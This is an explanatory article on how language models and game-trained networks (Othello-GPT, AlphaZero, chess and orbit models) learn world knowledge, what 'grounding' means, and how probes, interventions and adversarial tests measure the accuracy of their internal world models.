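# World knowledge from language and from games, and what grounding means for AI

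## What is being compared, and what does "grounding" mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by running the program on data and adjusting them to reduce its errors, so what the network learns depends heavily on the data. A network trained only on the moves of one board game can learn to play that game expertly but learns nothing about other subjects, while a network of similar design trained on a large share of all written text can answer questions about rivers, rust, divorce law and why people apologise.

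Researchers ask two questions about this difference. The first is how much of the world each network can learn about. The second is whether anything it learns is about the world, as a traveller's belief about Paris is about a city, or whether the network holds only patterns among moves or words, which people then interpret. Philosophers and engineers call the second question the problem of grounding.

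Breadth of knowledge and grounding are separate properties, and a system can have one without the other. A printed almanac covers an enormous number of facts, but its ink marks mean something only because readers know how to interpret them. A thermostat covers only the temperature of a room, but the metal strip inside it bends with that temperature whether or not anyone reads it. So a model's ability to answer questions on every subject doesn't show that its internal states refer to anything, and a model with one state that does refer to something may still know very little.

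### How the networks learn

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the training procedure. The network gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does the same thing on a smaller scale. After "the kettle is", it should give "boiling" a high probability and "Tuesday" a low one.

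In symbols, the network estimates P(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. Training lowers the average penalty, −log P, for the tokens that actually occurred. Giving the right token a probability of 0.5 results in a penalty of about 0.7 (with natural logarithms), while giving it 0.01 results in about 4.6. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody has to label the data, because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. This is why developers can use so much text. Developers call this first and largest stage of training pretraining.

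The same procedure works on games. A game of chess or Othello can be written as a string of moves, and a network can learn to predict the next move just as a language model predicts the next word. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on Othello moves.

Other game systems learn by self-play, in which the system plays against copies of itself and adjusts its play according to who wins. A child who plays noughts and crosses against herself soon learns that the centre square is useful, though nobody has shown her a recorded game. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. A "game-trained network" may therefore have been trained on other players' games or on its own. It is worth checking which, because the two kinds of training can expose a network to quite different positions.

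### Looking inside a network

As a network processes its input, it turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for some input or situation. In a simple example from Van Duijn and colleagues, the numbers count how often words occur near each other. The vector for "cherry" might have 442 in the column for "pie" and 2 in the column for "computer". The vector for "strawberry" would be similar, so the two words lie close together. Current models compute a new vector for a word in each context, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "withdraw".

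Some representations may correspond to a latent state, the hidden situation that produced the data, such as the board position in a game recorded only as a list of moves. If a network represents both the state of an environment and how that state changes, researchers say it has a world model. They have two main tools for testing whether a network has one.

Researchers can study a network's representations with a probe or an intervention. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact out of the representations. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change a representation and see whether the network's output changes with it. Both methods are useful because a representation can carry information that doesn't affect the output. Similarly, a wall thermometer and the strip in a thermostat both carry information about a room's temperature, but only the strip controls the boiler.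 You can discover this by warming each with your hand and listening for the boiler to shut off.

Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate how probes and interventions work on language models with a story from developmental psychology, in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. A probe can test whether the model encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. If researchers then change the encoded belief from blue to green, and the model answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the representation probably helps cause the answer. A probe alone is weaker evidence, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. A powerful enough probe may also learn to work out the answer itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore rank interventions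 as the strongest evidence. They find such evidence scarce, partly because interventions require access to the model's weights, which restricts most of the research to small models and narrow tasks.

### Factual, physical and social knowledge

World knowledge is information about physical things, places, events, people and institutions outside the training data. A model may have much more of one kind of world knowledge than another. Factual knowledge includes the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru. Physical knowledge includes the fact that a full glass pushed off a table will fall, spill and probably break. Social knowledge concerns what people believe, want and mean. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, an employee whom others praise only for always being on time is probably not held in high regard.

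Testing only one of these kinds of knowledge would not justify conclusions about all three. Reference books state capitals outright, but people rarely write down that a spoon stays where you leave it. Knowing where the pieces stand on a chessboard is knowledge of a latent state, which is not one of the three kinds. A chess network could have this knowledge in full without any information about wood, tournaments or nervous opponents.

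### The senses of "grounding"

In general, grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or representations and what they are about. The word came into AI largely through the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The problem is how a machine's symbols could mean anything by themselves, without a human to interpret them. Since then, researchers have used the word for several connections, and the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

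Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it stands for. The word "Paris" is grounded in this way, and a map of Paris arguably is too, because people can use both to receive and pass on information about the actual city.

Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to perception or bodily action. A person's concept of a football is grounded in this sense if it is intrinsically linked to the feel of kicking, the sight of a pitch and the sound of a boot on a ball. This was Harnad's own answer to the symbol grounding problem, and it remains a common meaning of the term in machine learning. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for instance, begins by defining symbol grounding as the way words get their meaning from sensorimotor experience of the real world.

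Relational grounding connects words to other words. For example, a learner who accepts that bachelors are unmarried males has connected "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male" without meeting a bachelor. Statistics about which words occur together also provide such connections, and language models learn a great many of them.

In communicative grounding, two speakers make sure they have understood each other, for example when one asks the other to repeat a garbled instruction. They aim to establish common ground, the things they both take as settled.

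Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of information. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections. It took a patient's symptoms and searched its stored medical facts and rules for likely causes and treatments.

Software companies have added a product sense, close to the epistemic one, in which an answer is "grounded" if the system has tied it to documents or data that it retrieved. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, a developer page from July 2026, lists "Search grounding" and "Grounding with Google Maps" among the features of a model for robots. Even there, the word refers to retrieving information, not to the robot's cameras and arms. The product sense describes how an answer relates to its sources, not what the model's internal states refer to. A grounded answer can also be false, because the retrieved page may be wrong.

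Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that, of their five senses of "grounding", only the referential one bears on whether a model's states are about the world. A model could be grounded in the other four senses and that question would still be open. If a system links the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog, we still have to explain what makes the image an image of dogs. The same question arises if the word is linked to a database entry. Cojocariu (2026) accepts this point in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* but argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved, so the point does not depend on Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution.

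Other writers divide grounding differently from the five senses of the word listed above. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) has three aspects of grounding: perceptual contact with the world, reliable channels of information from the world to the representation, and participation in a community whose members give each other reasons. Someone who writes "snow is white" has usually seen snow and felt its cold, while the paper concludes that a language model has only the grounding that people supply to it. The third aspect has no exact counterpart in the list of five, though communicative grounding is the closest.

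### One word in several systems

A text-only model (a language model trained on no images, sound or robot data) links "lemon" to "lime", "sour", "yellow" and "squeeze" because it has processed many recipes. Through these links, the word has relational grounding in the model, but it has no sensorimotor grounding because the model has no camera, tongue or hand.

A sorting machine in a packing plant might have a camera, a mechanical arm and an internal code that switches on when a lemon comes down the belt. The code is tied to sight and movement and is plausibly about lemons, but nothing in the machine connects it with sourness, trees or lemonade. If a customer complains of having bought a lemon, the machine has no way to find out whether he means a fruit or a bad car, while a chatbot with no camera can simply ask him. With a search tool, the chatbot can also state how much vitamin C a lemon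 contains and link to the table where it found the figure. This makes its answer grounded, in the product sense of the word, without changing its vector for "lemon".

The contested case is whether that vector refers to lemons. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can, based on a teleosemantic theory, which holds roughly that a state is about whatever it has the function of carrying information about. But in a later Brains Blog post, they write that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

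Saying only that a system "is grounded" therefore tells readers very little. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose that anyone making such a claim should first state which standard of meaning they are using, because a system may pass a test of reference to objects but fail a test of inference or social use. Results can be mixed even within one standard. Their demonstration agent, which moves around a toy grid, interpreted single symbols accurately but failed on a combination they had withheld.

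### Which models have learned from text alone?

Testing what text alone can teach requires a model trained only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière could describe GPT-3 (2020) and PaLM (2022) as trained on hundreds of billions of words of text. The leading models of 2026 learn from more than text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, the training data for the company's flagship includes written materials, images with text in them and audiovisual content, although the model produces only text. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining. Google (2026) lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pretraining data for its Gemini models, followed by reinforcement-learning data and records of human preferences.

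Models of this kind are multimodal, meaning their developers trained them on more than one kind of data. Google also pretrained Gemma 4, an open model whose weights anyone can download, on images, audio and video, so an open model is not necessarily trained on language alone. Van Duijn and colleagues note that they use "large language model" sometimes for language-only systems and sometimes for models that also process images and other kinds of data, so the label does not settle the question either.

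Each extra ingredient is another possible explanation for a model's success. A 2026 model may have learned that lemons are yellow from sentences or from photographs. If it tracks a changing situation well, training on computer code may have helped. Reinforcement learning adds feedback on whether an answer was right or an action worked, which predicting text alone does not provide. It also complicates the question of grounding, because Coelho Mollo and Millière's most direct argument that chatbots can refer to things relies on training after pretraining.

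Claims about text alone therefore need models that are known to be text-only, which are usually older ones such as GPT-3 or ones that researchers train themselves. These are mostly weaker than the leading systems. If a text-only model succeeds at something, text was enough, but if it fails, the cause may be its size or age, and a larger model might have learned the same thing from the same kind of text. It is easier to establish what game-trained networks learned from, because researchers can know everything that went into them.

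## What does a model trained on a single game learn?

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built Othello-GPT to test whether a network that predicts sequences well has only memorised correlations or has formed an internal representation of whatever produced the sequences. A board game suits this test better than ordinary text because a short program can work out the game's hidden state from the moves, whereas nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article.

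Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the new disc, and a square may change colour many times in a game.

### Training on lists of moves

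Li and colleagues gave the network a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four. The token for square A4 is item 4 in the vocabulary, which doesn't indicate that A4 is next to A5. The network's weights started at random, so it could learn the board's geometry only from the order of the moves.

The researchers trained separate copies of the network on two collections of games. One held about 140,000 championship games from online records, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. The other held 20 million training games of random legal moves. On unseen games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the copy trained on random play, 5.17% for the championship copy, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

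Memorising whole games can't explain this. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves, and Li and colleagues retrained the network without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square of the board as empty, black or white from the network's internal numbers. They began with linear probes, which only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. The lowest error rate was 20.4%, not much better than the roughly 27% that linear probes had on a network with random weights.

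A nonlinear probe, which is a very small neural network, did far better. Its error rate was 1.7% on the copy trained on random games, 9.4% on the championship copy, and about 26% on the untrained network. Even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so if the probe had been computing the board by itself, it should have done well on the untrained network too.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers changed the information inside the network. They paused the network while it was processing an unfinished game and adjusted its internal numbers until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, say E6 from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier results that still reflect the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the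 edited board. If there were ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

Across 1,000 test positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors after editing, compared with 2.68 without it. On a second set of 1,000 positions, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Legal play can never produce the positions in this second set, so the network could not have copied its answers from its training games. The internal board therefore helps to cause the predictions.

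Editing one square at a time also showed which squares mattered for each prediction. In the copy trained on random games, these were almost always only the squares that made the move legal. In the copy trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. This would be expected if the network had learned some strategy, because expert moves depend on the whole position. The same network design therefore learned different things from random games and expert games.

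### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes' failure depended on how the researchers had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 unseen games, while those trained on black and white never got above about 75%.

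The new labels suit the task better because Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves under the same rules, so a move's legality depends on who owns the discs and not on their colour. Every "mine" becomes "yours" when the turn passes, so a pattern that stands for "mine" accompanies black discs on one move and white discs on the next. A linear probe for black therefore gets contradictory signals. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) obtained 99.5% with the same relabelling, and their probe worked even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

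Editing the board became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues treated "mine" as a direction in the space of the network's numbers and pushed the representation that way:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the original representation, p is the direction for "mine" on a particular square, and α sets the size of the push. Applying this change at every layer flipped a disc as effectively as Li and colleagues' more elaborate procedure, with an average of 0.10 errors. Pushing in the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. These results strengthen the original finding, because a linear probe is too simple to reconstruct a game of Othello, so it can only read what the network has already computed.

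The internal board explains only part of the network's play. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board was. They suggest that the network has shortcuts for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed its endgame predictions as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. None of these tests settles how reliable the internal board is under unusual play.

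### The same game in seven language models

Othello-GPT is small, and its result might have been peculiar to its design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same games: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for predicting the next move. Error rates for predicting two moves in a row were higher, at roughly 3% to 6%.

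Yuan and Søgaard's results also help explain why Li and colleagues' championship copy made more mistakes. When they used 20,000 games from each collection, models that started without language training made fewer errors on championship games than on random ones. The championship copy's 5.17% error rate is therefore probably due to the small number of games available rather than any difficulty in learning from expert play.

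Some of the models were trained on language before Othello, and this often didn't help. With the full set of championship games, Bart had an error rate of 4.7% without language training and 13.7% with it. For Mistral, language training lowered the error rate slightly, from 4.2% to 3.3%.

Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' representations. They fitted a mathematical map from one model's representations to another's and measured how closely the results matched. The similarity scores ranged from about 69% to 97%, although the paper's abstract gives "up to 99%". They call one version of this procedure "unsupervised grounding" and present it as evidence that a model trained on a single kind of data can solve grounding problems. That claim goes further than the comparison supports. The comparison shows that networks of different designs arrive at similar representations of the game, but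 they all learned from the same lists of moves, and matching one network to another doesn't connect either to a physical board.

### Learning to win

Othello-GPT learned to predict moves, and nothing in its training rewarded winning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the choices made with search and its estimates closer to the actual results.

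AlphaZero was given the state of the board and had to learn which features of a position matter. According to McGrath and colleagues' 2021 preprint, its input lists where every piece stands, whose turn it is, who may still castle (a special move of king and rook) and how often the position has occurred. The input also separates the pieces of the player to move from those of the opponent, the same division that Othello-GPT learned through training.

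*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these features match the concepts human players talk about. This was an open question because AlphaZero was trained without human games. The researchers treated a chess concept as a function that assigns a number to each position. "Has both bishops", for instance, is 1 if the player still has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with human ideas such as king safety written into its code, and programmed 116 more themselves.

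For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer of the network and at many points in its training. They scored the probes for graded concepts with r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. The input already determines the whole position, so no layer can add information about it. A rising score therefore means that the network has put the information into a form a linear probe can read.

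The probes had difficulty reading many concepts until about 32,000 of the million training steps, after which the scores rose quickly. The preprint reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position from the tenth layer onwards, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. The probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. This suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before the search program runs.

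The researchers also examined the positions where the probe's estimate of the overall score was furthest from Stockfish's. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula doesn't need to account for such captures, because the rest of the program calculates them.

The match with human concepts was incomplete. Several concepts involving pawns had low scores, possibly because the researchers had restricted how many of the network's numbers each probe could use. Unlike the Othello researchers, McGrath and colleagues didn't edit the representations, so they showed a correlation but not that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves. A probe for king safety might be detecting something that tends to accompany it.

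### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probing for human concepts can only find concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people lack. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with inferior lines that its search had considered and rejected. For each comparison they looked for a direction v in the network's representations that satisfied

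v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's representation of a position in the chosen line and z⁻ is its counterpart in a rejected one. Among the directions that met this condition, they selected one that used as few of the network's numbers as possible. Such a direction stands for something that the good plan has more of than the bad plan. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

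Most of the candidates were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and kept the concept only if this "student" improved on new examples. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues reports that this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded concepts that they could describe equally well using the network's representations of human games.

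The surviving concepts are hard to put into words. In one example, White's queen and rooks are in position against a weakened black king, and most players would attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess, tried to learn such concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint gives these scores:

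| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. The fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching, then missed its move in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards. The study is encouraging evidence that AlphaZero has chess knowledge that experts can learn from, but it can't establish how much.

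The preprint also provides some of the causal evidence that McGrath and colleagues lacked. Schut and colleagues used their method to find directions for strategic themes that people had already named, then shifted AlphaZero's representations along those directions. This could improve its choice of moves in puzzles on the same theme, and the gain was largest for the directions that had passed earlier tests most reliably.

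### What the training data contain

These networks learned a great deal about their games, in AlphaZero's case apparently more than the best human players know. All of it came from data whose contents are easy to list:

| | Othello move lists | AlphaZero's self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Follows from the moves | Given in full |
| Whose turn it is | Follows from the moves | Given |
| Captures | Follow from the moves | Follow from successive positions |
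| Rules | Implied by examples of legal play | Built into the program |
| Good play | Absent from random games, implied by championship games | Learned from search and results |
| The physical game and its players | Absent | Absent |
| Everything else | Absent | Absent |

An Othello record is a list of moves. It doesn't contain discs or the colours black and white, which are people's names for the sides that moved first and second. Two champions in a final and two children playing on a phone would leave the same record if they made the same moves. From 20 million such records, a network can learn which squares a move captures, but not that discs slide off a tilted table or that Peru is a country. More games would make its predictions more reliable without adding these facts. Knowing about gravity wouldn't help it predict a move, so training wouldn't favour that knowledge even if the network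 could somehow acquire it.

Championship games carry some trace of the people who played them. A network could learn from them that strong players tend to avoid certain squares early in the game, but only as a pattern in the moves, because nothing in the move lists connects that pattern with people, their plans or their wish to win.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) helps clarify how learning a game differs from learning language. Freeborn holds that a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, is reliably connected to it and supports good predictions. He argues that whether language models understand language is a separate question from whether understanding language gives them a wider understanding of the world. For Othello-GPT, the target is the game itself. There is strong evidence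 that the model tracks the board, but its data don't connect the game to anything outside it.

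## How accurate are the world models learned from narrow data?

A network that nearly always predicts a legal move may still have a badly wrong model of the game, because most positions don't test the model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so a move is illegal only if its column has no room left. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program with no information about the board can give every column a probability of 1/7 and still predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

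Such a program's errors appear only over several moves. Suppose two boards are identical except that column 3 has room for two more discs on the first and three on the second. The same single moves are legal on both, but dropping three consecutive discs into column 3 is legal only on the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves will distinguish them. That sequence may be long, so a test of the next move alone can miss the difference.

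### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. In the first, two different sequences lead to the same state, so a network with a correct model should accept the same continuations after both. In the second, the sequences lead to different states, and the continuations the network accepts should differ where the valid ones do. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every token in it a probability above 1%.

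They applied the tests to networks trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north, east". The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the networks received none of it directly. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

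By the usual measures, all three did very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. The new tests gave much lower scores:

| Training routes | Next direction legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same state treated as the same | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
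| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The test for identical states is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences, and a single disagreement counted as a failure. A token with a probability of 1.1% after one sequence and 0.9% after the other would be enough to fail the pair. But two further experiments suggest that the test's strictness is not the only reason for the low scores.

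In one experiment, the researchers drew a street map from each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors can't explain this, because when the researchers corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

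The other experiment used detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen direction with the legal direction it had ranked lowest. A detour rate of 1% cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66% for the network trained on shortest routes. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of journeys would include any detour. Most journeys with even one forced turn therefore seem to have failed. The network trained on random walks handled detours far better, presumably because its training routes had included many streets that a sensible driver would avoid.

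The same contrast appears in Othello. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested both original copies of Othello-GPT. The random-play copy scored 98% or more on every test. The championship copy scored 0% on the test of whether it treats identical boards alike. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its own, only 5% of its games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the random-play copy. The strongest evidence that Othello-GPT has an accurate world model therefore applies only to the random-play copy.

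### Orbits without gravity

A network could also have a fairly accurate model but fail to use it for anything except its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise one way rather than another when the data allow several. The researchers fine-tune a network (train it a little further) on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the true state. They repeat this with many such sets and check whether the network's answers to new inputs also depend on the state.

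Their main example is planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, so the researchers wanted to know which of the two a network's behaviour would resemble.

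Researchers trained a network of 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an r² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor even for our own solar system, where they had supplied the true force at 1% of the points.

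To find out what law the network's answers followed, they fine-tuned it on a larger set of solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't contain the distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally senseless. The procedure itself worked, because a simple predictor that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law in all five samples.

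The Othello results are less clear-cut. After training to predict the next move, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) scored 0.70 for giving the same answer on identical boards and 0.62 for giving different answers on different boards, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network more inclined to rely on the board in new tasks. But Othello training did help with specific tasks. After both networks were trained to tell whether black or white had more discs, the one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

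The researchers' suggested explanation is that the trained networks tended to treat two different boards alike when both allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Training to predict the next move seems to have taught the network only as much about the board as it needed for that task.

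### From Kepler to Newton

A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces the missing force law to choices in the set-up, starting with the tokens. The orbit network represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, each with a vector that started at random, so the vectors for neighbouring points were initially as unrelated as those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. In the released network, a linear probe for position had an r² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Newton's law requires the distance to the sun, which the network could hardly compute from such imprecise positions.

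Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the networks to correct for such errors.

These two changes produced a Kepler-like network. With the previous 100 positions as input, its representations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (r² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The r² for the force rose to about 0.999 only when the researchers cut the input to the last two positions, which lowered the r² for the ellipse to about 0.9.

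The reason lies in the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the sun. Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse reliably, so a network that receives only two has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 points it can continue the curve instead. That also gave more accurate long-range predictions, because one noisy point matters less among 100.

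This result refutes any claim that transformers can't represent forces, but much of the original finding still holds. Liu and colleagues read the force with linear probes and didn't test whether their network would apply it to a new task. The sun's gravity was the same in all their simulations, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They chose an input of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. A researcher studying an unknown system wouldn't have that knowledge, and would see predictions get worse after making the change that revealed the law.

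The follow-up also shows that "wrong" is sometimes too strong a word for a network's world model. Planets do move in ellipses, so the Kepler-like network had an accurate description of the orbits, although that description doesn't explain them.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. In symbols, if W(s) is the set of legal continuations of a sequence s, and m(s) is the model's choice, then soundness requires

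m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal s that doesn't end the game. One counterexample is enough to show that a model is unsound. This definition also avoids the 1% cut-off in the taxi tests, which Balogh and Jelasity consider arbitrary.

Checking every game of chess is impossible, so they built adversaries to look for counterexamples. An adversary plays White against the model and may only make legal moves. For each legal move, the strongest adversary checks the probabilities the model would then give to illegal replies, and it plays the move that leads to the highest probability for any single illegal reply. It doesn't try to win, and will give away its queen if that makes an illegal reply more likely.

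The researchers trained 24 chess models, using six collections of games and four training methods. Each attack began after ten moves from one of the model's own training games. The results below are for ordinary next-token training:

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 99.8% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.5% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 95.8% |
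| 500,000 high-quality games | 96.40% | 99.8% |
| 8 million games by chess programs | 99.77% | 78.7% |
| 16 million human games from the website Lichess | 99.85% | 65.4% |

In these attacks, the models picked at random from their four most probable tokens. When the Lichess model always chose its most probable token, the adversary's success rate fell to about 39%. More data helped throughout, but none of the 24 models was sound.

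The attack success rates include more than illegal moves, because an attack also counted as successful if the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the adversary succeeded 97% of the time when the model always chose its most probable token, but only 45% of the games ended in an illegal move. In the rest of the successful attacks, the model wrongly predicted the end of the game. These are still errors about the rules of chess, but they're different from moving a piece to a square it can't reach.

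In chess, unlike in Othello, the model trained on Lichess games looked more reliable than the models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves were steering play back to familiar positions, since it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones. They therefore started games with random legal moves. With 20 random moves, the success rate against the Lichess model rose from 39% to 67%, and with 60 it reached 86%.

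Networks still struggle with unfamiliar positions even when their training includes the correct board after every move. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full state of the game, including castling rights and the move count. Accuracy on new human games largely levelled off at about 18 million weights, but accuracy on random games still differed between designs at the largest size tested, about 43 million. At the two smallest sizes, transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the game from move to move. Some of the errors in these studies may therefore come from the transformer design rather than from learning by prediction itself.

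### Does the network use its board?

Balogh and Jelasity also examined whether their chess models used the board that a probe could read from them. One of their adversaries chose moves to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. This attack was often weaker than playing random moves, although it should have been powerful if the models relied on that board. When it succeeded against the Lichess model, about four-fifths of the model's illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so the model made those moves despite having the information needed to reject them.

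Training the models to produce an accurate board didn't help much either. With 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from about 96% to 100%, while the strongest adversary's success rate stayed at 97% to 98%. The researchers also calculated which changes to the final representation would improve the decoded board and which would improve the predicted move, and found that the two kinds of change were almost unrelated. They conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in choosing the next move.

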